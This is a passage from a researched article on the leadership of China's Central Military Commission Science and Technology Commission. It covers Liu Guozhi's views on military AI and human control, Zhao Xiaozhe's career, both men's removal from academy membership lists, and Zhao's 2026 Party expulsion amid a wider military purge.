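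Liu's prediction that AI would change operations and equipment has held up well. The prospect of overtaking has much less support, but he gave no date or measure for it, and the opportunity could be real even if nobody takes it.

### Human control and the risks of AI

In the March interview, Liu came close to the question of human control when he said he expected "human-machine hybrid" intelligence to be the highest form of future intelligence. His forecast was that people and machines will think better together than either can alone. This leaves open whether a person must approve each attack, supervise the system with the power to stop it, or set its mission and let it run. Kania distinguishes approval, which keeps a human "in the loop", from supervision, which leaves the human "on the loop".

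Liu's quoted remarks from 2017 do not address who should authorise the use of force or what might happen if an AI weapon failed. This does not show that he was indifferent to these questions or approved of autonomous weapons, since a published interview depends on what the journalist asks and what the editors print.

The subject was open to public discussion in China. In *AI and the next revolution in military defense*, written for China Daily in June 2017 after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, Zhu (2017) likewise presented AI as the next military revolution, but also asked how to handle the security problems that its inappropriate use might cause. Many of the experts in Bresnick's sample feared more specifically that unreliable systems might start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on their own side. They also thought such systems might fight less well, which gives the PLA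 a military reason for caution as well as a moral one.

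## Who has led the commission since Liu

Zhao Xiaozhe, a vice admiral and an engineer of naval command systems, succeeded Liu as director. Biographies date the handover to 2021 but cite no official notice, so the year is approximate. Liu still held the post in September 2020, and by August 2026 newspapers were calling Zhao the commission's former director. On 29 October 2026 the Communist Party's Central Committee confirmed Zhao's expulsion from the Party.

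### Zhao's career

Zhao, born in July 1963, comes from Dalian. In 1980 he entered the computer science department of the college that became Dalian University of Technology. He earned a master's degree there in 1987 and a doctorate in 1992, both in systems engineering, which deals with making many components work together. He then taught for many years at the Dalian Naval Academy and ran its institute for combat software and simulation. *久未露面 中共中央军委科技委原主任赵晓哲被中工院除名院士* (2026), in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, describes this work in detail.

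Zhao specialised in command and control. A warship's command system typically combines reports from radar, sonar and other ships into one picture, helps the captain decide which targets matter, and passes orders to the weapons. According to Lianhe Zaobao, Zhao led development of a family of combat software for surface ships and built a three-level system of decision aids for fighting at sea. His work on how the navy develops software included a maturity model for military software, a type of model usually used to grade how reliably an organisation produces it. The newspaper also credits him with the management system under which China develops its own combat software.

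Zhao won four national prizes for scientific and technological progress between 1996 and 2009. He became a rear admiral in 2009 and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering in 2011. Before he became a deputy director of the commission in June 2018, he had been a part-time member of its predecessor, the General Armament Department's science and technology committee. He later rose to vice admiral, the naval equivalent of Liu's rank.

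Liu sat on the Central Committee in the term that began in 2017, and Zhao in the term that began in 2022. Two cases are too few to prove that the seat came with the directorship, but they suggest that the director had more political standing than the commission's modest grade implies.

### A background closer to AI

Zhao was better placed than Liu to judge a proposal for AI that speeds up command decisions. He had studied how commanders use information and built decision aids from which such software developed, while Liu had researched how to generate pulses that disable electronics.

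Knowing how to manage traditional combat software, which follows rules engineers write, only partly prepared him for models that learn from data. Lianhe Zaobao's summary of his research does not mention artificial intelligence by name.

Zhao had been a deputy director for about three years, so promoting him was an ordinary choice and does not prove that the CMC wanted an AI specialist. Choosing a naval officer fits the reform's wider aim of reducing the ground forces' control over armaments, but one appointment is weak evidence for that too.

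### The academies' lists

On 18 August 2026, Lianhe Zaobao reported that the Chinese Academy of Engineering's online list of members had shrunk from 978 names to 977, and that Zhao's was the one missing. The academy had also deleted his personal page and an article about his return to his old university, and removed his name from an October 2022 page listing the academicians newly elected to the Central Committee. The last deletion shows most clearly that the academy was doing more than updating its membership list, because Zhao's election in 2022 would still be a fact if he had simply given up his title later.

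The same day, Caixin's Chinese report added that Liu's name was no longer on the list of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The report establishes only the latest possible date for his removal, which may have happened well before Zhao's and need not have had the same cause.

Some headlines went further than this evidence. Caixin wrote in its English headline that both men had lost their academic titles, and Lianhe Zaobao wrote in its headline that the academy had struck Zhao off. Caixin was more careful in its Chinese headline, writing that the academy had taken down Zhao's biography.

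The difference matters because the academies have formal rules for ending a membership. China News Service's *两院修章程立新规* (2014) describes the charters that both academies adopted in June 2014. The Chinese Academy of Sciences urges members to give up the title if their conduct seriously damages its reputation. It revokes the title in especially serious cases, or if a member has broken the law or harmed the national interest. Members may also give up the title voluntarily, and they lose it automatically if they take foreign citizenship. The engineering academy's rules on misconduct are much the same.

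A name may be missing because the academy revoked the membership, the member resigned, or the academy hid the entry while a case was pending. According to Caixin, the names were removed without any official announcement, so outsiders cannot tell which of these happened. Nothing further is documented in Liu's case. The removal of his name is not a finding of misconduct and does not support any particular allegation against him.

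### Zhao's expulsion from the Party

The Party punishes a senior officer in several steps, and Zhao's case became officially visible only near the end. The steps are clearer in the cases of two more powerful men: Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, chief of staff of its Joint Staff Department. (Nothing in the record makes Liu Zhenli a relative of Liu Guozhi, whose surname is very common.)

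The authorities opened investigations into both men in January 2026, Lianhe Zaobao reported. On 28 August the national legislature's standing committee removed them from the state CMC. On 21 September the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body, decided to expel them from the Party. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports that the CMC had already decided to expel them from military service and that their cases would go to military prosecutors. The investigators accused them of forming cliques and taking bribes in return for promotions. The full Central Committee still had to confirm the Party expulsions.

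That confirmation came at the committee's meeting of 26–29 October and also covered Zhao. Xinhua's communiqué of the meeting lists him among 16 military figures whose "serious violations of discipline and law" the CMC had examined. The committee approved the CMC's report and confirmed 33 expulsions, including those of the 16. The communiqué does not specify what Zhao did or give the date of the Politburo's original decision on him. Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli appear in the same list, but that doesn't mean the accusations of bribery and clique-building against them also apply to Zhao.

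The table shows what the official announcements and news reports established about each man by the end of October 2026.

| Step | Liu Guozhi | Zhao Xiaozhe | Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name off an academy's list | By 18 August 2026 | By 18 August 2026 | Not applicable |
| Formal loss of academician's title | Not documented | Not documented | Not applicable |
| Investigation | Not documented | Implied by the CMC's report on his case | January 2026 |
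| Expulsion from the Party | Not documented | Confirmed 29 October 2026 | Decided 21 September, confirmed 29 October 2026 |
| Expulsion from military service | Not documented | Not documented | Announced 21 September 2026 |
| Referral to prosecutors | Not documented | Not documented | Announced 21 September 2026 |
| Criminal conviction | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

The communiqué does not name Liu Guozhi, but this is only weak evidence about whether there is a case against him. The Central Committee has to confirm the expulsion of its current members, and Liu's membership ended in 2022, so a case against him would not need to come before this meeting.

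Long absences from public view are also a poor guide. In August, Lianhe Zaobao named 17 senior officers who had not appeared in public for some time, drawing partly on a list in the Hong Kong newspaper Ming Pao. Zhao was one of the 17. Only seven of the 17 appear among the 16 military cases in the October communiqué. The other ten may still have been under investigation or out of sight for other reasons.

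### The purge around the commission

Zhang Youxia's fall is more directly relevant to the commission than most of the other cases. He had been Liu's superior in the General Armament Department, and he and Xu Qiliang were the two vice-chairmen who had publicly backed closer work with private companies. Xu died in June 2025, so the commission's outreach to civilian inventors lost both supporters within about eight months. The fact that Zhang was once Liu's superior does not show that his case was connected to the removal of Liu's name.

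The campaign had reached other defence scientists before August. In February, Caixin's *China Ousts Three Senior Defense Industry Figures From Legislature* (2026) reported that the national legislature had expelled three people from the defence and nuclear sectors, two of them top scientists. In March, Caixin's *Three Top Defense Scientists Removed From China’s Elite Engineering Academy* (2026) described the quiet deletion of Wu Manqing, Zhao Xiangeng and Wei Yiyin, all former executives of state-owned arms companies, from the same academy list that Zhao Xiaozhe was later removed from. The academy was therefore already removing defence scientists without explanation five months before it removed him, which makes a special campaign against the commission less likely.

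AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that after the removals of 28 August, the state CMC had only two active members out of an original seven, one of them Xi. The other was Zhang Shengmin, who had become a vice-chairman in October 2025 and joined the Politburo at the October 2026 meeting. The legislature announced no replacements on the day of the removals.

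The commission's main gain from the 2016 reform was that it reported directly to the CMC. It still formally does, but in August 2026 that meant reporting to two men who also had to supervise the rest of the CMC's staff and an army in the middle of a purge. A director seeking a decision on a research programme had fewer people to persuade but probably had to wait longer to see them.

### The present director

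Caixin calls Liu and Zhao the commission's previous two directors and does not name a later one, so a new director may have taken over or the post may be vacant. Lists that still show Zhao as director are out of date.

It is also uncertain when he left, but he had gone by 18 August 2026, more than two months before the Central Committee confirmed his expulsion. If the CMC removed him when it began to examine his case, as is normal, the commission may have had an acting or new head for much of the year.

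### Effects on military research

Most published argument about the purge concerns the Party and the armed forces as a whole, so applying it to research takes some inference. The official view is that removing corrupt officers strengthens the military. The statement Xinhua carried on Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli described a force with "greater cohesion and combat effectiveness". On 30 October Zhang Fuhai, a senior Party discipline official, told reporters that the leadership had "eliminated serious hidden dangers" in the Party, the state and the military, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026).

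These claims are plausible. If senior officers sold promotions, as the investigators found, some of the people who judged research proposals or signed contracts may have bought their posts. Honest replacements would choose better projects and protect favoured suppliers less. But the statement includes no measure of combat effectiveness, and it comes from the leadership that ordered the purge.

Other analysts warn that tighter control under the discipline drive may slow local initiative, as Loo (2026) reports in *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*. They were speaking of the whole country, but the commission looks especially exposed. Its work depends on officials who will back unusual ideas from people outside the arms industry. An investigator can easily mistake a bold project that failed for a waste of money or a favour to a friend, so these officials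 have good reason to pick established suppliers and modest goals. In May 2026 the CMC also issued new measures for supervising senior officers.

Analysts cited by Hürriyet Daily News think the purge is mainly Xi's way of preparing to extend his rule at the party congress in late 2027. If they are right, any effect on research is a side effect, and the disruption could last at least until the new leadership is in place.

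In the short run, delay seems more likely than improvement, and it should be worst at the top, where the commission sets priorities and asks the CMC for decisions. Work already under way is better protected because the laboratories answer to other bodies, multi-year grants can continue, and China's civilian AI companies do not need the commission's permission to build better models. The more serious danger is that able scientists will avoid military work. Younger researchers considering a career like Zhao's will have noticed that at least five senior figures in defence research have now disappeared from the academies' lists.
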